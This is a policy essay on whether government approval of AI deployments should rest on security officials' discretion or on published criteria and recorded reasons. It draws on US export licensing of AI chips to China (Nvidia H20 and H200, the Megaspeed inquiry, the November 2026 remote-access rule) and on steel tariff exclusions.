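# Security Discretion or Published Criteria in Government Approval of AI Deployments

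## Discretion, published criteria and recorded reasons

Government approval of AI deployments means that a developer may not release an AI model, or may not offer it to certain customers, until a public body agrees. The point where the deployment must wait is called a gate. Governments have long had gates for medicines, aircraft designs, nuclear reactors and exports with military uses. Gates for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, are recent. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls, without published criteria, to force two models made by Anthropic off the market, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). The same month, *Trump's shadow AI policy* (Axios, 2026) described a wider pattern of company-by-company interventions, in which firms had to deal with personalities and politics as much as policy.

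A government that can stop an AI release could leave the decision largely to the judgment of security officials. Under this approach, called discretionary security review, officials decide case by case on national-security grounds and withhold some or all of their criteria or reasons. The alternative is to bind the decision with published criteria, which are tests for approval that anyone can read before applying, and recorded reasons, a written account of each decision that the applicant, an overseer, a court or the public can check. A government can adopt some parts of this alternative without the others, so it has more than two options.

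### Three separate features

The American administrative lawyer Kenneth Culp Davis distinguished three ways to control officials' discretion in his book *Discretionary Justice* (1969). *Culp*, a review of the book by the sociologist Albert Reiss (1970), summarises the scheme as using rules to confine discretion, openness to structure it, and supervision and review to check it. For a gate, the factual questions are whether the agency publishes its criteria, whether it records its reasons and who may read them, and whether somebody outside the agency can review the result and change it. The three gates below are invented, and each has exactly one of these features.

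| Invented gate | Published criteria | Recorded reasons | Outside review | What a refused developer can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agency posts a test and a pass mark, then answers yes or no | Yes | No | No | Run the test again and guess what went wrong |
| Officials judge each model as they see fit and write a full memo for a closed file | No | Yes | No | Nothing, though an auditor may find a pattern years later |
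| Officials judge as they see fit and write nothing down, but a panel can hear the case afresh | No | No | Yes | Argue the whole case again before people who start from zero |

The safeguards marked "yes" in the grid vary widely in usefulness. Having to write a memo that only a minister may read makes the writer somewhat more careful, but it doesn't help the developer fix the model. Outside review is less useful the more a court practises judicial deference, accepting the government's judgment on a matter without weighing it afresh. Review also works badly without a record. In ordinary US administrative law, an agency must look at the relevant data and explain its action satisfactorily, a standard that Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect would govern every part of an AI licensing scheme. A judge can test that explanation, but the panel in the last row has none to test and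 would need its own technical staff.

Reiss guessed that openness did most to protect individuals but was also the easiest safeguard for officials to subvert, as when a judge presides over an open courtroom but settles matters in chambers. His main complaint was that Davis's book offered no evidence that unconfined discretion had led to injustice, or that Davis's remedies had reduced it anywhere. The complaint was fair, and it is a good reason to examine how real approval gates have worked before trusting arguments based on their design.

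According to Mark and Scher, US free-speech law requires licensing schemes to set clear standards, decide promptly, allow access to the courts, and put the burden of justifying a refusal on the government. A deadline would be a useful addition to Davis's scheme, since an agency could otherwise refuse an application by never answering it. It is unsettled whether these safeguards apply to AI models. The Supreme Court has not ruled on whether software or the output of a language model counts as speech, and a scheme that regulates only the time, place and manner of speech, regardless of content, does not need them.

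### Rules and standards

A published criterion can be so vague that a developer learns almost nothing from it about whether its model will pass. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives "Frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" as an example of a principle, and contrasts it with a requirement to evaluate a model for dangerous capabilities by a set protocol. Legal theorists call the vague kind of criterion a standard and the specific kind a rule.

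The usual starting point is Louis Kaplow's economic analysis, *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), which distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while an adjudicator gives a standard its content afterwards. A rule need not be simple and can run to hundreds of pages. When an AI release needs government approval under a standard, the official decides what "safe" requires when the application arrives, which is before the release but after the developer has spent the money to train the model.

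Rules cost more to write, because somebody has to do the research in advance. Standards cost more to apply, because everybody has to do it again each time. Let R and S be the costs of writing a rule and a standard, and r and s the costs of applying each of them once. Over n decisions the rule costs R + nr and the standard costs S + ns. The rule is cheaper once

n > (R − S) / (s − r)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agency needs $6 million to write a detailed rule for AI models and $1 million to write a standard. Applying the rule to one model costs $50,000, and applying the standard costs $250,000. The threshold above which the rule costs less overall is then $5 million divided by $200,000, or 25 decisions. An agency that reviews 500 models a year would pass that threshold in under three weeks, while one that reviews 10 a year would need two and a half years to reach it.

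Those figures include only the agency's spending. Kaplow's application costs also include what people spend on working out what the law requires. Suppose each developer spends $100,000 on lawyers, speculative testing and waiting under the rule, and $600,000 under the standard. The threshold falls to just over 7 decisions, and the small gate now does better with a rule in its first year.

| Invented example, first-year cost | Rule | Standard |
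|---|---|---|
| 10 models, agency's costs only | $6.5 million | $3.5 million |
| 500 models, agency's costs only | $31 million | $126 million |
| 10 models, developers' costs included | $7.5 million | $9.5 million |

An agency that considers only its own budget will tend to choose vague criteria for an approval process with few applicants, even where vague criteria cost more overall. Approval of frontier models would probably be more like this case, because few developers build them.

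Among other simplifications, the formula treats the rule as permanent, but in a fast-moving field n can include only the decisions an agency makes before it has to rewrite the rule. US procedure makes rewriting slow. According to Mark and Scher, a significant rule can spend up to 90 days in review at the White House budget office, 30 to 60 days in public comment (180 for a complex one) and up to 90 more days in final review. That is seven or eight months in the ordinary case, not counting drafting. If the agency wants to collect standard information from developers, it needs a separate approval that can take more than 200 days. In the invented example, the small agency would never recover its outlay on a rule that became outdated after a year.

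The formula also omits the benefit of planning. Kaplow's second point is that people are more likely to follow a rule they can easily read beforehand than a standard that is given content only later. A developer that knows the test can build in safeguards before training, so some dangerous models never reach the approval stage. That benefit may well be larger than every cost in the table. The formula also leaves out abuse of power. It treats each use of a standard as an honest attempt to apply it, and s includes only the cost of the official's time, with nothing added for decisions made out of a grudge or as a favour.

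### The case for discretion and the case for rules

Probably the best argument for discretion is that people who write criteria can list only the dangers they have thought of. Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments begin with high-level principles and move towards rules over time. They say this advice assumes that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, that many safety practices are immature, that developers can cope with uncertainty, and that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. Anyone who rejects those assumptions, they say, might prefer more rules. But their principles are public, and they want regulators and third parties to watch closely how developers comply, so their argument supports broad criteria but not unpublished ones.

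Discretion also has the advantage of speed, since an official can sign an order in an afternoon. But agencies can already issue rules quickly under US law. Rules that concern military or foreign affairs functions are exempt from the public comment period, and an agency can skip it for other rules if it has "good cause". Mark and Scher cite a 2012 survey by the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, which found that agencies had issued about a third of federal rules without notice. Urgency is a reason to cut consultation short, but an agency can still publish the finished criteria the same day, so only a true emergency justifies publishing nothing.

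Secrecy is a harder objection to answer, because the reason for refusing a model may be a working method of attack or may point to an intelligence source. A court case can spread the information the government wants to contain, and Mark and Scher note that officials often prefer administrative penalties to a public trial in leak cases for this reason. Still, the government usually needs to protect the evidence and seldom the criteria. The Atomic Energy Act, for example, makes information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons secret from the moment it is created, but defines that category in a public statute. Reasons are harder to publish than criteria, though one option is to issue a public decision with a classified annex.

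Published criteria can also be gamed. A developer that knows the test questions can train its model to answer them, and Schuett and colleagues warn that specific rules encourage a box-ticking attitude. An agency can reduce this risk by publishing what it measures and the pass mark while keeping the questions secret. But a developer that fails a hidden test can't tell whether the test was fair, so someone outside the agency has to be able to examine it.

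Equal treatment is the argument for rules that doesn't depend on cost. Davis thought officials did reasonably well where rules bound them, and that the worst injustice occurred where they had the most discretion and emotion or political favouritism could decide a case. "The power to be lenient is the power to discriminate," he wrote. Reiss objected that rules also leave officials with choices, and that more detailed rules can increase discretion by giving officials more provisions to choose among. Agencies with scarce resources also enforce selectively, whatever their rules require.

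Even if Reiss is right about how often favouritism occurs, published criteria make it easier to detect. Suppose an agency approves one company's model and refuses a similar one from a rival. If the criteria are published, outsiders can check both models against them. Under discretionary security review, the difference might reflect secret intelligence or a personal connection, and outsiders can't tell which. This also harms honest officials, who have no way to show that they decided fairly.

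### Capture

A regulator is captured when it comes to serve the firms it regulates, or other private interests, instead of its public purpose. The economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) gave this idea a theoretical basis without using the word "capture". As Carrigan and Coglianese explain in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, he treated regulation as a product that industries buy from politicians with campaign money, jobs and help at elections. The state sells the use of its coercive power in four forms: subsidies, control over who may enter a market, rules that hinder substitutes or help complementary products, and price-fixing. Firms generally prefer control over entry to subsidies, because they have to share a subsidy with every newcomer. The public tends to lose because each voter has little at stake and so little reason to study the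 matter as closely as a firm with a fortune at stake does.

Government approval of AI models controls entry to the market, so on this theory incumbents should be tempted to shape it. Stigler's own evidence was thin. He found, for example, that US states set stricter limits on trucks where rail journeys were short, which is where trucks competed most with trains. Carrigan and Coglianese suggest that states with long rail journeys may instead have set looser limits because they had fewer people, and heavy trucks do less harm on empty roads. Within a decade the federal government was deregulating airlines and trucking, which fits poorly with the idea that regulation exists to keep competitors out.

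Later writers kept the economics but softened the conclusion. In Sam Peltzman's 1976 model, a regulator balances industry against consumers to win the most political support, so neither side gets everything it wants. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss pointed out that some behaviour only looks like capture. For example, an agency that inspects a familiar, well-behaved firm less often than a newcomer may just be using its time sensibly. Carrigan and Coglianese conclude that influence varies in degree and may differ between writing standards and enforcing them.

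Sources disagree about how exposed AI regulation is to capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) holds that capture is more likely where innovation is rapid, where industry knows more than its regulators and where a few firms hold most of the resources, and that AI is a prime example. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that capture can happen without corruption but doubts that the regulated firms are the main worry. It argues that technology companies have seldom lobbied for barriers against competitors, and that many other interests, such as a profession that fears automation, could try to sway a central regulator.

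Both published criteria and discretion are vulnerable to industry capture, but lobbyists have to act at different times. With published criteria, they have to succeed while the agency is writing the text. Mark and Scher suggest modelling safety tests on industry standards, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies, because this would help the government show a court that its tests are narrow. That may be sound legal advice, but it would also let the largest incumbents draft the entry requirements for everyone else. With discretion, lobbyists can try again at every decision, and if they succeed, there is no published text for a rival or journalist to read. The theory implies only that outsiders are more likely to notice capture when rules are published, not that it happens less often.

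### Four yardsticks

Predictability is one measure for comparing approval processes as different as export licensing and drug approval. It is how well a competent applicant could forecast the decision and its date from public information before committing money. Published criteria help, but predictability is still low if the criteria are vague, or if they are precise but officials keep changing or waiving them.

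An approval process resists capture and lobbying to the degree that its outcomes depend on the merits of the application rather than on who is applying. The best evidence comes from comparing similar applicants with different political connections. Carpenter and Moss's caution applies to such comparisons, because an applicant's good record can be a proper reason for lighter treatment.

Protection of sensitive information covers both the government's secrets and the applicant's. A developer seeking approval may have to hand over trade secrets, which US freedom-of-information law lets an agency withhold from the public. A system does well on this measure if it protects details that would cause harm if released, but it gets no extra credit for withholding harmless ones.

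Safety performance is whether the approval process stops what the government set it up to stop and lets the rest through. Approving a dangerous model counts against it, and so does blocking a safe one that people would have put to good use. Evasion also counts against it, since a refusal achieves little if the buyer gets the same capability elsewhere. Safety performance matters more than the other three and is the hardest to measure, because nobody observes the harm that a blocked model would have done.

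## Export licences for AI chips

Export licensing was the first tool the US government used to decide who could have advanced AI hardware. The rules are public, but the government almost never publishes individual decisions. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern exports of goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses.

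### How an application works

An exporter first finds the item's classification number in the Commerce Control List, a public catalogue of sensitive items. The most powerful AI chips are classified under 3A090, and computers built around them under 4A090. The exporter then checks whether items with that number need a licence for the destination country. Chips under 3A090 need one for China, which is in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo.

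Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

Nvidia's H200 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the main threshold of 4,800. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China after BIS tightened its limits in October 2023, performs 148 trillion, for a TPP of about 2,370. A further limit on computing power per square millimetre covers some smaller chips, but the H20 is below that limit too. Anyone with a chip's data sheet can calculate these figures, so this part of the system is highly predictable.

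An item below every threshold can still need a licence because of who will use it and for what. The end-use rules cover exports that the exporter knows will go to a weapons programme, a military intelligence service or certain supercomputers. "Knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability that they will. The end-user rules cover buyers on the Entity List, a public list of foreign companies and people that BIS considers a risk.

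If a licence is necessary, the exporter applies online and names the item, the quantity, the buyer and the intended use. BIS has nine days to act on the application or refer it to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, which then have 30 days to make a recommendation. A department that misses the deadline counts as having no objection. If the departments disagree, a committee takes up the case and its chair, a Commerce official, decides. A department that disagrees with the decision has five days to appeal to a panel of assistant secretaries, which votes by majority. The case can then go to a Cabinet-level board and finally to the President. The regulations allow 90 days for the whole process, not counting certain delays, such as the time officials take to check a foreign buyer's premises.

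The regulations also set a review policy for each kind of export. A presumption of approval means officials grant the licence unless they find a problem. A presumption of denial means they refuse it unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to grant it. Case-by-case review has no stated presumption. BIS can therefore open or close a market by changing the review policy, without changing the control list. Approvals usually come with conditions, such as a maximum quantity, a ban on resale or a duty to report deliveries.

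Before refusing a licence, BIS must send the applicant a letter giving the legal basis and, as far as national security allows, the specific considerations behind the decision. The applicant has 20 days to respond and can later appeal, but only to the Under Secretary who heads BIS. Applicants whose cases stay pending get no such letter.

In fiscal year 2023 BIS handled about 38,000 licence applications, took 38 days on average and refused about 2 per cent. These figures cover everything from valves to aircraft parts, so they are a poor guide to AI chips. They are also out of date, since Reuters reported in August 2025 that thousands of applications were stuck at the bureau.

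### Letters to a single company

BIS can also impose a licence requirement on one company privately. Several end-use rules let it inform an exporter that a specific transaction needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk of misuse or diversion. Exporters call the written notice an "is-informed" letter. BIS does not have to publish the letter, consult anyone beforehand or show that the item exceeds a threshold on the control list. It can give the notice orally if a written version follows within two working days.

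In August 2022 BIS used such a letter to stop Nvidia from selling its A100 and H100 chips to China without a licence. A public rule on chips of that class followed about six weeks later. Used this way, the letter is a reasonable stopgap because it prevents a rush of shipments while officials draft a public rule, but it becomes a substitute for the rule if officials never publish one.

The public learned of the 2022 letter because Nvidia is publicly traded and had to tell its investors. A privately held company would have had no such duty. This matters for AI developers because several have been privately held and BIS used an is-informed letter on AI models in June 2026.

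### Secrecy and the courts under the 2018 Act

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its powers, keeps licence applications, licensing decisions and related information confidential, even when someone files a freedom-of-information request, unless the Secretary of Commerce finds that release is in the national interest. This protects applicants as well as the government, because an application names customers and quantities that a competitor would like to know. It also prevents applicants from finding out how BIS treated others.

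The Act also exempts BIS from most ordinary administrative procedure. Under section 1762, BIS does not have to give notice of a new export control rule, invite comments or delay its start. The months of consultation that Mark and Scher describe for other federal rules are therefore optional for export controls. BIS relied on that section in January 2026 to put its revised policy on the H200 into force on the day of publication (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026).

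Section 1762 also bars challenges to BIS's export-control decisions under the statute people usually use to sue federal agencies. Challengers can still claim that BIS violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers. The Chinese textile maker Changji Esquel claimed that BIS had exceeded its powers by putting it on the Entity List. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington held that Esquel had to show that BIS had broken a clear and mandatory command in the export-control statute, and Esquel lost. Judges often defer to the government on security, but here Congress had already put most of the question outside their review.

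Congress can still obtain licensing information, because BIS must give it to a committee with jurisdiction if the chair or the senior minority member asks. The Act lets the committee publish confidential material if it finds that secrecy would be against the national interest. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, invoked the Act to publish data on AI chip licences for China, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

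Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that companies had asked to send 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China and that BIS had approved 879,868 of them, or about 26 per cent. The remaining 74 per cent may include pending applications as well as refusals. J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) reports that BIS approved 21 applications, an average of about 42,000 chips each. Tencent and its subsidiaries received permission for 150,000 chips and Alibaba for 75,000.

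Both companies are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, as are two other approved buyers, Baidu and BYD. Inquisitr reports that some of the buyers were added to the list only after BIS had cleared their licences. Being listed does not by itself rule out an export licence, and there may have been good answers to the Pentagon's concerns. But a total shows only how many chips BIS approved, and outsiders cannot judge whether it was right to approve them without knowing its reasons.

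### Nvidia's sales to China

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and five days later it said the requirement would last indefinitely. Its stated concern was that the chips could end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with the published thresholds, which had not changed. The company took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments.

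The government reversed itself three months later. In mid-July, days after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump, Nvidia announced that officials had assured it they would grant the licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the change to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August Trump said that he had asked Huang for 20 per cent of the revenue from H20 sales to China and had settled for 15. AMD agreed to pay the same share of revenue from its own China chip. Nvidia told investors later that month that officials expected to receive 15 per cent or more but had published no regulation requiring it.

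The legality of such a regulation is doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 Act forbids BIS to charge a fee for considering a licence application. The question hardly came up, because Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20 and Nvidia sold very few.

In December 2025 Trump announced that he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a far more powerful chip, with the US government taking a 25 per cent cut. The announcement followed a recent summit with President Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Huang, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report in AsiaOne.

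BIS put the policy into a rule on 15 January 2026. The rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Those limits are just high enough to admit AMD's MI325X, which the rule names alongside the H200. To qualify, an exporter has to certify among other things that:

- sales to China will not delay any order from a customer in the United States or divert factory capacity from American users;
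- the total computing power of the product shipped to China and Macau will not exceed 50 per cent of the total shipped to American customers since its launch;
- the chips are not for military or intelligence users, who must not get remote access to them either;
- the buyer has physical security and screens its own customers, and any cloud provider among the users will not pass on models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without BIS's permission;
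- an independent laboratory in the United States will test a sample from every shipment.

These published criteria are detailed, but an applicant that meets them all gets only a case-by-case review. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls this a "discretionary case-by-case licensing policy", and the rule has no test for when BIS should grant a licence. BIS can also disqualify a testing laboratory "at any time and for any reason", which suspends the policy for every exporter using that laboratory until the exporter finds another. Outsiders can't check compliance with the 50 per cent cap, because it depends on sales figures that companies submit in confidence.

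The laboratory requirement also lets the government collect its quarter as a tax on imports and so avoid the constitutional ban on taxing exports. Nvidia's supplier makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to enter the United States for testing before they can go to China. On entry they incur a 25 per cent tariff, which Trump imposed by proclamation that same January.

BIS seems to have started approving licences before it published the criteria. The released approvals run from December 2025 to May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The earliest approvals may have been proper, since officials can overcome a presumption of denial, and they may have been for weaker chips. If any were for the H200, though, BIS judged those applicants under a policy described only in the President's announcement.

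Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, reports that the head of BIS, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. By then Beijing was also issuing import licences case by case, and the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, adds that each company's American allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

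Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that it had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. AsiaOne also carries a report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not admit them in bulk. If those chips accounted for all $2.4 billion in sales, each would have sold for $4,000. An H200 costs tens of thousands of dollars, so either most of the chips were sold outside that quarter's figure or the estimate is too high.

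| Date | Decision | Form it took |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | The H20 needs a licence for China | Private notice to Nvidia |
| July 2025 | The government will grant H20 licences | Private assurance, which Nvidia announced |
| August 2025 | The government takes 15 per cent of H20 revenue | Bargain between Trump and Huang, with no regulation |
| December 2025 | Approved Chinese customers may buy the H200 | Presidential announcement |
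| January 2026 | Case-by-case review on stated conditions | Published rule |
| January 2026 | A 25 per cent tariff on the chips | Published proclamation |
| December 2025 to May 2026 | Licences for 879,868 chips | Confidential decisions, which Congress disclosed in November |

### The Megaspeed inquiry

Licensing works only if the chips stay with the buyer named on the licence. In November 2026, Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore with facilities in Malaysia, became the most prominent test of this. US officials suspect it of passing Nvidia chips to China. No charges are public, and the company says its business is lawful and that it has hired outside lawyers to investigate.

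The Department of Justice (2026) published the official chronology on 17 November in a joint statement with the Commerce Department. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring found suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list. Also in June, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's site and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

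Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* separates the confirmed facts from what unnamed officials have told reporters. The officials say that in August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel emailed the BIS investigators, saying Kessler had given permission to contact them about the case. According to them, the staff declined a meeting and forwarded the emails, and within hours Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". Later that year Commerce paused its work at the Justice Department's request. 吳 (2026), in *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導*, also describes a *Financial Times* report that Commerce delayed putting Megaspeed on the Entity List.

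Commerce denies any impropriety and says that it acted "strictly by the book". The joint statement promises to correct inaccurate reports but does not identify them. It also doesn't mention the emails or the Entity List, or say when the case was handed to the Justice Department, so it doesn't settle whether there was a pause. A pause would not by itself show impropriety, because prosecutors often ask an agency to stand back so that its civil inquiry doesn't interfere with a criminal case. An honest official in that situation would give the same reply that Kessler reportedly gave his staff.

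Two on-the-record remarks cast some doubt on the denial. On 13 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said about the affair that "Commerce has the pen", and three days later Trump said of Lutnick, "He might have delayed it." According to Public Trust Tracker, Singapore's government asked Washington for help in September 2025 and got "limited information or assistance".

The case also led Huang to resign from Nvidia in November, after he acknowledged a relationship with the former Megaspeed executive whom BIS had interviewed. Unnamed US intelligence officials suspect her of working for China, but NPR had not verified that claim when it published *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). The article notes that nobody knows whether she influenced his lobbying on chip exports.

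### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced a new chip rule on 15 November, days after Huang resigned. The rule addresses a gap that smuggling inquiries don't cover: a Chinese company that could not import a chip could still rent time on one in another country. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre in any country if the exporter knows it will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country such as China. Officials will review applications case by case. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

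"Significant" means more than 12 million units of TPP in total, or about 760 H200s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres count together if their operator links them to work as one, so a company can't avoid the control by spreading the chips over several buildings. The control also applies to chips that are already abroad if their owner starts serving Chinese customers above the limit. Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the limit before the rule have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

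A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS says the risk of diversion there is higher than normal. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Ang (2026) reports in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* that Singapore responded by saying it did not condone companies using their association with the country to get around other countries' laws.

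The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes both the drafting of the rule and the decision to issue it to the National Security Council and the Treasury. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) that they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. The rule itself opens in the usual way, with the Department of Commerce establishing the new restrictions.

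The release does not explain the attribution. Commerce may have wanted to distance itself from a rule it disliked, or to reassure critics that officials outside the Megaspeed controversy had been in charge. Companies now have to guess who will interpret the rule, because Commerce officials have the legal power to grant the licences but their bureau has publicly disclaimed responsibility for drafting it. The rule took effect on 19 November without prior comment, though BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

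### Lobbying, bargaining or a change of judgment

Nvidia's influence may explain part of this sequence. Huang had access to the President, and the company regained permission to export the H20 within days of a meeting and won permission to export the H200 after months of lobbying. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who say that Kessler pressed his staff to speed up the approvals.

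The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because Huang lobbied more or less continuously and any favourable decision was bound to follow some lobbying. The lobbying also failed at least once. On 9 April 2025 news reports credited a dinner at Trump's Florida club with sparing the H20 from export restrictions, but the government told Nvidia the same day that it needed a licence. An official who speeds up licences may be doing a company a favour or carrying out a policy that the President has lawfully chosen.

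There is also a respectable policy argument for the sales. If Chinese developers can buy American chips that are a generation old, they have less reason to build their systems around domestic ones, and the revenue pays for American research. The January rule fits that argument fairly well. It excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, capped the volume and kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites outside China, all terms that Nvidia is unlikely to have chosen. But the rule gives little justification for the change. It states that American leadership in AI requires it, without explaining why chips that had been too dangerous to sell to China in December were safe to sell in January.

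The trade talks are a third possible explanation, and probably explain the timing of both reversals better than the other two. Lutnick linked the H20 decision to magnets, and the H200 decision came after a summit. If the administration was using chips to bargain, its decisions may not have depended on Nvidia's merits as an applicant or on a new assessment of the risk. Lobbying could still have influenced what Trump was willing to trade away.

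The scandal probably affected the date of the November rule more than its contents. NPR reports that the administration had resisted further controls before the scandal, which suggests that the scandal pressured it into issuing the rule. But the law firm Wiley calls the rule "long-awaited" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, and Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that it runs to 132 pages. Officials are unlikely to have written that much in the few days after Huang resigned.

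On balance, the evidence points to influence over general policy more than to favouritism in single licences. AMD got the same revenue terms as Nvidia, and the January rule was open to both. Nobody has produced a case in which BIS approved one company's sale and refused a rival's on similar facts. But the departments' recommendations, which would reveal such a case, are confidential under the Act. There are also too few sellers to compare connected applicants with unconnected ones statistically, as researchers have done for tariff exemptions.

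### Performance on the four yardsticks

Exporters can predict which products need a licence much better than whether they will get one, and even the first depends on the government leaving the thresholds alone. A rule can also mislead companies if it isn't repealed when the government stops enforcing it. BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips and some AI models, in January 2025. In May it announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it "in the future", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. BIS did not formally repeal it until the November rule, 18 months later. Morrison Foerster say that companies were unsure in the meantime which parts still applied, and that the new rule contains contestable claims about whether earlier data-centre deals were legal.

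Review by four departments protects against capture of any one of them, since a department that thinks Commerce has been too generous can appeal its decision. However, the appeals end with the President, so this protection does little when the lobbying starts with him. In the H20 case, Trump negotiated the price in person with the applicant's chief executive.

The system protects sensitive information well, but it arguably keeps too much secret. There are obvious reasons to keep a buyer's security arrangements or a seller's order book confidential. The harm in publishing how many chips BIS has approved for China is less clear, yet the public learned the number only through a congressional committee.

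The safety performance of export licensing is the most doubtful. Because the threshold was published, Nvidia knew exactly how powerful a chip it could build for China, and it built the H20. The controls covered shipping, so remote access to the chips remained open for four years after the first chip rule. Smuggling has continued, although the Department of Justice says 17 defendants have been charged in six investigations under the Trump administration, over semiconductors worth billions of dollars. The United States approved several hundred thousand H200s, but few have reached mainland China, mainly because the Chinese government would not let them in.

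## Lobbying and exemptions from the steel and aluminium tariffs

BIS has approved too few AI chip licences, and published too little about them, for a statistical test of whether lobbying works. But it has also run a much larger and more open programme, which granted exemptions from the steel and aluminium tariffs. In March 2018 President Trump imposed tariffs of 25 per cent on imported steel and 10 per cent on imported aluminium, on the grounds that imports threatened national security by weakening American producers. Manufacturers that couldn't get the metal they needed at home could ask the Commerce Department to exclude a product from the tariff, and BIS decided each request.

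From 2018 the Office of the US Trade Representative ran a separate exemption programme for tariffs on Chinese goods. This programme is easy to confuse with the one for steel and aluminium. It provides the strongest evidence of political favouritism, while the metals programme provides the best evidence on record-keeping.

### How a steel or aluminium request worked

Under its published criteria, BIS could exclude a product from the tariffs if American producers did not make enough of it or did not make it well enough, or if a specific national-security consideration required it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in *Steel and Aluminum Tariffs* (2020) that companies had filed more than 106,000 requests by November 2019. BIS had decided none of them on national-security grounds, although national security was the legal basis for the tariffs.

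The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Decisions on Exclusions from Section 232 Tariffs Were Not Transparent* (2021) describes how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handled exclusion requests. BIS posted each complete request on a public website, and domestic producers had 30 days to object. From September 2018, the applicant had seven days to rebut an objection, and the objector then had seven days to reply. BIS normally approved requests that drew no objections. For the others, the International Trade Administration (ITA), another part of Commerce, compared the two sides' written claims and recommended a decision, which BIS generally followed. BIS then posted a short decision memo based on a standard template. An exclusion usually lasted a year, and the rules did not provide for an appeal.

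Requests that drew an objection usually failed. Up to June 2019, BIS approved 16 per cent of them, compared with 82 per cent of requests that drew no objection. The department said the tariffs were meant to work this way, because an objection showed that an American company could supply the product. That is a fair answer as long as someone checks the objector's claim.

### Unrecorded contacts and missing reasons

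In October 2019 the inspector general sent the Secretary of Commerce an alert, *Certain Communications by Department Officials Suggest Improper Influence*. Investigators had examined more than 100 meetings and phone calls between officials and interested companies over 13 months, and found no official record of what was discussed in any of them. Some of the companies had planned to raise pending requests. BIS had also reconsidered several approvals at an objector's request, although there was no appeal procedure. The investigators had no evidence that it withdrew any of them. In another case, BIS changed an internal screening criterion within days of hearing from an objector, in a way that was likely to increase rejections. The investigators found no sign that applicants knew about the objector's message.

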